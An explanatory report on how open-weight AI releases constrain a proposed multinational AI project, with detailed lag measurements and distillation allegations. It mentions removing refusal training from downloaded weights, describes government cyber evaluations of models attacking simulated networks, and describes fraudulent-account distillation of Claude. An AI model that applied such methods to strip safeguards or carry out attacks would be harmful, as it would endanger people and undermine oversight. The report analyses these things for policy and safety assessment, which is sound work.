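# Open-weight AI models from outside a joint international AI project, and the pressure they put on it

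## What does it mean for open releases to put a floor under a joint AI project?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France and Meta in the United States have all released such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, which means they keep the weights to themselves and sell access over the internet. In recent years several researchers have proposed that a group of states should fund, build and govern the most advanced AI together, much as European governments did with the particle physics laboratory CERN. Some of them also want those states to stop or slow its development everywhere else. A joint project can bind its members, but a developer in a country that never joined can still build a model and publish its weights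 for everyone, including the members' own citizens. How much this harms the project depends on how far outside developers trail it and on what the project is for.

### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

A language model consists of a fixed sequence of calculations and a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The biggest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The program converts a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer through multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next word. In training, the developer runs the model on enormous quantities of text, compares its predictions with the words that came next, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts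 the cost of the leading training run at about $0.5 billion in 2025 and projects $6.6 billion for 2028. Training produces a set of files that fits on an ordinary hard drive and costs almost nothing to copy.

The developer of a closed model controls it because it holds the weights. It can filter requests, keep logs, close an account, repair a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer has none of these controls over their copy. They can run the model without the developer's knowledge and train it further for a tiny fraction of the original cost. Further training can also remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, since that tendency is stored in the weights like everything else it learned.

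There are practical limits on what outsiders can do with open-weight models. The largest need a server full of specialised chips, though cloud companies rent these by the hour. Developers often keep the training data and code private, so outsiders can modify the model but can't rebuild it. Many also attach a licence. Abecassis and colleagues point out that Meta's licence for its Llama models rules out most military uses. A developer can sue someone who breaches a licence, but the licence doesn't enable it to take back copies that have already been downloaded.

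Once enough people have copies of a model's weights, nothing can recall them. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had put the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests did not bring the copies back. A government can fine a publisher or order a website to delete its copy, but every downloaded copy is complete, works offline and can be copied again. The best open-weight model therefore sets a floor, a level of capability that anyone can have whatever a joint project decides. Each more capable release raises that floor permanently.

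The other end of the scale is the frontier, the highest capability any model has reached at a given date. People outside the leading companies see only the public frontier, because those companies have stronger models they have not released. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it, and it is currently months rather than years.

### The floor argument

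The worry about open releases is at bottom an argument about what happens when one party stops and the others do not. It goes like this:

1. Developers outside the joint project train models and publish the weights, not far behind the frontier.
2. Nobody can recall those weights, so the floor only rises.
3. The project slows down or stops, perhaps to study a model that its own staff do not yet trust. The outside developers keep going.
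4. The project's lead shrinks until the floor reaches its best model, and anyone can now have for nothing what the project was holding back.
5. The project must therefore start advancing again before that happens, or lose its relevance.

The time between steps 3 and 4 is the project's pause budget. If outsiders are eight months behind, they will catch up in eight months if the project stops completely, or in sixteen if it continues at half their speed. A longer lead allows a longer pause, which is why some designs for a joint project begin by spending heavily to get further ahead.

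Step 4 depends on the assumption that the outsiders' speed is unrelated to the project's, but the two may be closely related. If outside developers make much of their progress by training on the outputs of stronger closed models (distillation), the floor should rise more slowly when the project stops releasing anything new. If they rely on their own research and chips, its rise need not slow at all.

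A closed rival would overtake a paused project just as surely as an open one, but the project has more ways to deal with it. A closed rival is one organisation, so the project can bargain with it, press its government for sanctions or invite it to join. The rival can also turn away dangerous customers. Once a model's weights are published, there is nobody left to bargain with about that model. People who could never have trained it gain its capability at once, and the price of using it is pushed down towards the cost of running the chips.

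Step 5 depends mostly on the word "relevance", which covers at least three things that a joint project might lose separately.

One is control over dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. While only the project has such a model, it decides who may use it and for what. Once an open-weight model can do the same, the project loses that control. Building a stronger model might help with vaccines or detection, but it would not restore control, because the weaker model stays in circulation. Control therefore depends on the absolute level of the floor, and whether it has reached the point at which a capability becomes dangerous. The project's lead affects only how much warning it has. So on this meaning the argument's conclusion does not follow from its premises. A project that has lost control over a capability has reason to prepare defences, and had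 reason earlier to try to prevent publication, but it has no particular reason to race.

Open releases affect the project's income differently, because customers compare its model with the free ones. They will pay only for what the free models can't do for them, so a new advance does help income while the advantage lasts. If free models handled ordinary office work well but were still very bad at designing weapons, the project could lose most of its sales while keeping control of all the dangerous capabilities.

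Political influence is the hardest of these to measure. It is the project's ability to get other governments to join, accept inspection or hold back their own developers. This depends partly on offering something those governments want and cannot get elsewhere, so a free model of nearly equal quality makes access to the project's model a weaker inducement. The members would still have other means of persuasion, such as their control over the supply of advanced chips, so the project might well keep its influence longer than its income.

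### Which designs depend on a monopoly

No joint project with a monopoly on advanced AI exists, and no group of states has agreed to create one, so how such a project would fare against open releases is hypothetical. Four of the five main designs are only proposals. The fifth has government backing and funding, but its founders do not claim a monopoly.

The purest case of a monopoly is the Multinational Artificial General Intelligence Consortium (MAGIC), proposed in 2023. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its signatories would enforce a global moratorium on all other advanced development, fund the consortium jointly and share the benefits equitably among themselves. Narrow AI, built for particular tasks, could still flourish outside it. The aim is to reduce the existential risk from systems that escape human control. Open releases from a country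 that had not signed would defeat this design if they reached the forbidden level, because its safety case depends on nobody else having such systems. The proposal does not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what rules would enforce a ban on large training runs, and an outside developer would test both.

The philosopher William MacAskill wants a monopoly too, though a more limited one. His work-in-progress note for Forethought, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran the first global satellite communications network. "Intelsat for AGI" would build artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand,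 plus four countries included for their place in the semiconductor supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could buy in, and MacAskill would encourage China to do so. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, including any release of model weights, would require a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

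Members would ban all frontier training outside the project. A narrower wording elsewhere in the note covers only the training of frontier models for AI research and development. Non-members that stopped such training would get a share of the benefits, and other non-members would lose AI-related trade with the members.

MacAskill's main reason for the monopoly is breathing space. He expects a period in which AI speeds up its own development, and he thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time during it "could be hugely valuable". The floor argument is strongest here, because the pauses he has in mind are about as long as open models' current lag. His partial answer is that the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to put it decisively ahead. He would accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange for being able to stop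 and start. How long the project could pause would then depend on how quickly outsiders can reproduce what the larger runs achieve.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) proposes a joint project that would come close to a monopoly in stages. The United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training together at highly secure sites. He expects this partnership to be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one state or by the largest technology companies. It would start as a pilot, grow as the results justified more investment, then absorb the remaining projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. It could therefore begin work while it still had competitors.

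Belfield would restrain outsiders mainly by controlling hardware. Under a companion agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without a certified system of AI regulation could not import the most advanced chips. The plan openly assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of computing power. Belfield concludes that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could afford the investment that frontier training will need by 2030, but he concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case. It had already weakened somewhat a year later, when Abecassis and colleagues cited DeepSeek and Mistral as developers that had come close to the frontier for less money. An outside developer can also put a floor under the project without reaching the frontier, because trailing it by some months is enough and costs less.

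The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues does not rely on a monopoly. Its thirty or so authors include several from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They write for "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have considerable AI resources but could not build a frontier model alone. By their figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They think bridge powers face a choice between depending on American or Chinese systems, whose owners could cut them off, and being weakened by going without. They propose that these countries pool computing power, data and talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

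A project of this kind is trying to catch up, so it has no lead to lose by pausing. But open releases give finance ministries a reason to ask why they should pay billions for something close to what they can download. In reply, Abecassis and colleagues point to the limits that licences impose. They also expect security agencies in the leading states to press for an end to open releases as the models become dangerous, which would let open models fall further behind the leading ones. And they expect the market to give a few leaders lasting advantages rather than turn AI into a commodity, with interchangeable products sold at little more than the cost of supply. If they are right about both, the floor argument is much weaker for every design. If they are wrong, the bridge powers would still own the means of making their next model, but the expense would be harder to justify.

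The one project that states have launched is smaller than any of these. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's communiqué, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes a non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities. The laboratory is also meant to keep talent in Europe and lead to new companies. It is due to start with more than €1 billion, and private partners, including Schwarz Digits and the chipmaker AMD, have made a seed commitment of €800 million over five years. The participating countries also plan to contribute 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, for five years. Operations should begin in the second quarter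 of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

About 11,400 chips running all year without a break would deliver 100 million GPU hours. Jupiter, a single German supercomputer, has more than twice as many chips, at 24,000. The think tank CFG, which has campaigned for a "CERN for AI", estimated that such an institution would need €30–35 billion in its first three years. EFAI could hardly aim at a monopoly with a budget of 100 million GPU hours. The motive its backers give is closer to the bridge-power one. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, complained at the same Paris summit that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and called for investment where the risks of dependence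 were greatest.

The Élysée describes the laboratory as "open" and its research as "based on open science". Open science can mean publishing papers, data and code without weights, so the phrase does not by itself commit EFAI to releasing its models. If the laboratory releases them, EFAI will be a joint project that helps raise the floor, and any member state that later also joined a monopoly project would have to reconcile the two.

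## How far behind the closed frontier are open-weight models?

The lag between open-weight models and the closed frontier affects how tightly the floor constrains a joint project. Published estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about two months to ten. Much of that spread arises because researchers choose different tests and count the months differently.

### How researchers compute a lag

Researchers calculate the lag using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They take an open model's score, find the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high, and count the days since that closed model came out. If the open model scores *s* and that closed model came out on date *T*(*s*), the lag on date *t* is *t* − *T*(*s*).

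In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) measured the lag with the Progress Index, on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis scores models from different years on a common scale. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed, because the count from 1 September continues until a better open-weight model comes out.

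On a chart, the lag is therefore a sawtooth that rises by a day every day and drops when a better open model appears. A measurement taken on the day of a big release will be near the low point. This may partly explain why a new open model sets off talk every four to six months that the gap has never been smaller, a pattern the AI researcher Lambert (2026) described in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*. At release, by Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and the earlier Kimi K3 was 95. Ergo, which Amazon published on 1 December, was 175 days behind. It is the best American open-weight model, but it did not reduce the lag, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and scored higher.

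The research institute Epoch AI avoids the saw-tooth problem by averaging over every day in a period. It also measures the lag from the last day the frontier was still at the open model's level, whereas Raschka measures it from the day a closed model reached that level. An open model that exactly equalled the best closed one would therefore have some lag by Raschka's rule but none by Epoch's.

Epoch AI also allows for error in the scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The index's scale is arbitrary, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To see how much chance affects the scores, Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, even if it scored lower in the rest.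 By this rule, the best open model was four months behind on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher than the closed model's.

The average gap over the same period was 8 points on Epoch's scale, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI found that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take nearly seven months. By this rough check, the stricter figure of six months is probably a better reading of Epoch's data than the headline figure of four.

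### The measurements side by side

Epoch AI has estimated the lag several times. In October 2025, it found that open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of about three months since January 2023. Its running list of research, *Open-weight models*, includes later results for particular skills.

Two government bodies have also measured the lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested hacking skills. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026). Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Z.ai is a Beijing company that publishes the weights of its GLM models.

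CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, which differs slightly from comparing closed models with open ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, about twice its October 2025 figure for how far open models trailed closed ones. Meta's Llama models, which were American and open, account for at least part of the difference. By early 2026 the leading open models were all Chinese, so the two comparisons had become nearly the same.

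In 2026, a separate group of researchers compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and split the results by whether the test questions were public.

| Who measured | Tests | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2023 | October 2025 | 3 months (7 points) |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for January to May 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months (8 points); 6 months on the strict rule |
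| 17-benchmark analysis | Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| 17-benchmark analysis | Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, four fields | July 2026 | About 6 months (level with GPT-5.2) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber only | July 2026 | About 4 months (level with Claude Opus 4.6) |
| AISI | Cyber, open models of January to September 2025 | 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
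| AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

CAISI named the closed models that GLM-5.2 had matched but did not say how many months behind GLM-5.2 was. The months in CAISI's two GLM-5.2 rows are the time between the models' release dates.

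### Why the figures disagree

The widest split in the table is between public and private tests, with open models lagging nearly twice as long on tests with unpublished questions as on public ones. The 17-benchmark analysis set thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

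The likely reason is that developers can prepare for a public test. They may train on its questions by accident, or build practice tasks that closely resemble them. Epoch also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) suspects that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, because they want to appear close behind. But he calls it naive to attribute their results to that alone, and considers the models "genuinely strong".

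However, the private figure may be somewhat too high. Evaluators who want to protect their questions often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host lowers the score. OpenAI also had some access to one of the private mathematics benchmarks, which could have raised the closed models' scores on it.

The size of the gap depends just as much on which tasks are tested, even within a single field. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it reported that the model was slightly ahead of the best American models on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, with 84.5% against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3 was well behind on ExploitBench, where a model must turn a flaw into a working attack, scoring 54.4% against 78.0%. In a six-hour trial on a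 third test, it completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

Open models also do relatively worse on long tasks. AISI gave models 70 short exercises, each testing a skill such as breaking a cipher or finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. AISI then ran the models on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the cyber frontier even when Anthropic released it.

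AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't follow a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

### The joint British and American test of Kimi K3

Assessments of how Kimi K3 compares with closed models differ widely. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week later, the two government institutes published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which put the model well behind the best American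 ones.

On ExploitBench, the institutes gave each model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scored how far it got towards taking control of the machine. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

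The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. The simulated network has no defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody has given it a way in.

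The evaluation was preliminary, and the institutes did not convert the results into months. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the way it hosted the model limited the tests the institutes could run. Kimi K3's place on their chart of cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than the other models'. The institutes also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which remain on in the versions customers use, so they compared Kimi K3 with the closed models' full ability. That is the right comparison for a joint project that wants to know how far its own capabilities are ahead of what anyone can download. By Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was about three months behind at release, but a project concerned with cyberattacks would have been wrong to assume the same gap in cyber ability.

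### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro is the longest official estimate for 2026. CAISI adapted its method from item response theory, which examiners use to rate students and exam questions on the same scale. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

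On the evaluation's published scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro makes its odds about 14 times as high, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro had an even chance. V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind the closed frontier.

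The eight-month estimate depends heavily on three tests. CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, and on six of them it finished within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5. It trailed by 33 to 39 points on the other three: a set of hacking challenges, the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The hacking challenges and the puzzles were each the only test in their field. Counting only the nine benchmarks, these three tests carry about half the total weight, and giving them less would shorten the estimated lag. In CAISI's defence, a real difference would appear on the harder tests, because easier ones leave little room for a gap. All four models in its comparison scored 90% or more on every mathematics test.

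A more basic objection is that outsiders can't check all of CAISI's evaluation. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and keeps it private, with good reason, because developers could train on it if it were published. CAISI is also awkwardly placed to judge Chinese models, because its parent department wants a particular result. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, NIST quoted the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, as saying it made clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI therefore needs to show that it didn't choose its tests to produce the result the department wants.

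CAISI provided some evidence for this. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It ran V4 Pro on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on a well-known science test, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely.

CAISI's July results are also hard to reconcile with a bias against Chinese models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a gap of only four months, and AISI found the same match on its own short exercises. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and GLM-5.2's scores would have been 5 to 10% lower without it. The analysis of 17 benchmarks also supports the eight-month figure, since it found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests. Eight months seems a fair estimate for V4 Pro on hard and unfamiliar tasks, but too long for work that public benchmarks cover well.

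### Models that closed developers have not released

All of these lags are measured from the day a closed model went on sale, but its developer had it earlier. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis report that 218 days passed between OpenAI finishing GPT-4's training and releasing the model. They estimate a delay of 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Claude Fable, assuming that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026. Closed developers also withhold some models entirely, for safety or commercial reasons, so Epoch warns that its estimate may understate the true gap.

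Only the difference between closed and open developers' release delays should be added to the lag, because open developers also have to test and prepare their models, and sometimes hold them back. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that in August 2026 Z.ai was letting only selected security partners use GLM-5.3. By October, however, Epoch was listing it as the top open-weight model for cyber skills. The difference in delays can't be calculated from published data. If closed developers take longer over safety testing, as seems likely, their real lead is longer than the table suggests. A joint project would know when it finished its own model, so it could measure its lead more accurately than outsiders can.

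### A short lag on an index and usefulness at work

Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their selection of tests for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. But they prefer Fable for their daily work. They credit Anthropic for the products it has built around the model, such as its programming tool Claude Code, and they think developers can raise their public benchmark scores by training on close imitations of the tasks.

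Lambert similarly found open models less reliable over long sessions, and he had to start again more often than with closed ones. He expects open developers to find it harder to keep up as closed developers move into specialised work such as accounting, law and health care, where the training data are more private. He admits there is very little evidence so far on how models compare in those fields.

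These are the judgements of a few heavy users, mostly about programming, and they don't all agree. Cloutier and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue, but they say nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite the alarm it caused in January 2025. So an index can overrate an open model that is still good enough for a great deal of paid work.

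### The range, and whether it is changing

The evidence suggests that open-weight models are about four to eight months behind the public frontier, and six months is a reasonable single figure. Epoch's strict rule gives six months, its points scale gives nearly seven, and its cyber index gives six to seven. CAISI's overall result for GLM-5.2 is about six months. Shorter estimates, such as Raschka's two to three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, come from a general index in the first weeks after a strong release, while estimates of eight to ten months come from private tests. Open-weight models are probably further behind the closed developers' unreleased models, by an unknown amount.

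It is much less clear whether the lag is shrinking. The best evidence that it is shrinking comes from AISI, whose estimate of the lag in cyber fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that in each new era, open models took about half as long to match the first leading closed model as they had in the era before. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which opened the second era. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. But three eras are very few data points for a trend, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the boundaries and benchmarks in hindsight.

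Other measurements suggest that the lag is growing. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that it was smallest around January 2025 and had since grown on both public and private tests. Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four. CAISI's May evaluation led The Decoder to run the headline *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

Several of these changes may come from differences in method. Epoch's 2025 estimate had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, so four months is well within it, and Epoch changed its averaging method between estimates. CAISI's overall figure seems to drop from eight months to six between May and July, but CAISI left abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, out of its July tests. Raschka's lags at release for the leading open models, from Llama 3.1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, are 71, 130, 95 and 64 days, which show no consistent trend.

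A change in the trend would take time to show up, because researchers can measure a gap only after an open model has closed it. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI's July estimate of 4–7 months is how long open models took to match closed models from before those jumps, and AISI does not treat it as a forecast for the newer ones. For now the data fit a lag that has fluctuated around half a year since 2025 without a clear trend.

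## What keeps the gap short, and would a closed joint project widen it?

Open-weight models have stayed about half a year behind the frontier while closed developers sold access to nearly everything they released. A joint project that kept its models to itself would end that access, so the past lag may be a poor guide to the future lag. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, propose asking how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down. They divide the capability of Chinese models into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments and returning staff. Outside developers in other countries also combine their own work with what they borrow from the frontier.

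How much a closed project would widen the gap depends on how much of outsiders' progress comes from borrowing. Suppose the frontier and the best open model both gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the frontier's recent pace, so the gap between them stays constant. If a share *b* of the outsiders' gains comes from borrowing and the project cuts all of it off, they gain only 14(1 − *b*) points a year, and the gap grows by 14*b* points a year. Each year of secrecy then adds three months to the lag if *b* is a quarter and nine months if it is three quarters. Outsiders would probably do more research of their own once they had less to copy, so the formula somewhat overstates the effect.

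### What closed developers allege about distillation

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. They object when a rival secretly asks one of their models a great many questions and trains on the answers, against their terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

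The numbers have since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and gave counts for five of them. Because the periods differ, the last column divides each total by the number of days it covers.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
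| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Others have made similar accusations. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable, The Decoder reported. On 8 September, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). In July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Kimi K3 was a product of distillation, according to The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*.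 By the end of September OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

According to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charges as lacking evidence and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This argument has some force for Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable only about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3, by the dates Cloutier and colleagues give. That is too little time to train a large model from scratch on Fable's outputs, but it may be enough to use them in the last stage of training. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models.

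Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, defended distillation as a common technique and called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Neither he nor Anthropic is neutral. SenseTime is one of the seven laboratories in Anthropic's September report, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and is the only source for its counts. Even if every count is correct, the counts measure how much the laboratories took, not how much they gained from it.

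### How much distillation shortens the lag

Controlled experiments show that distillation works, but how much it helps depends heavily on the task. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and compared this with training it on only the questions and final answers. With the worked solutions, it scored 52 to 55% on school mathematics problems, against 3% without them. On harder competition problems, it scored 12 to 16%, against 11%. The comparison isolates what the reasoning adds, but the student model is at least a hundred times smaller than the leading open models, and nobody can convert these scores into a gap measured in months.

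The best attempt at a general estimate is Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho. Ho examined smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family into which DeepSeek had distilled its R1 model. On one mathematics test, they did as well as ordinary models that had used orders of magnitude more computing power in the first stage of training. On a test of hard science questions, they matched models that had used only several times more. Ho also considered Olmo 3, which beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so he treats sixfold as the most that distillation could have saved in that case. His "weak" guess is that, across a broad range of skills, distillation cuts the computing power a developer needs by a factor of several, though probably not by a factor of ten.

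Ho adds that distillation works less well for smaller student models. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest, while its largest distilled version scored 72.6% and its smallest 28.9%. For reasoning, a developer also still needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. Getting enough data is less of a problem. About 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, were enough to distil R1, and Ho estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude.

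Hacking skills offer a rough test of how much distillation matters. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so a rival can distill Claude's general reasoning and programming but very little of its hacking ability. If distillation matters a great deal, open models should be further behind in hacking than in other areas. Kimi K3 was, and The Decoder took this as support for the allegation against Moonshot. Epoch AI's figures also show a longer lag in cyber, at six to seven months against four overall. On this reading, access to Claude's answers would shorten the lag by two or three months.

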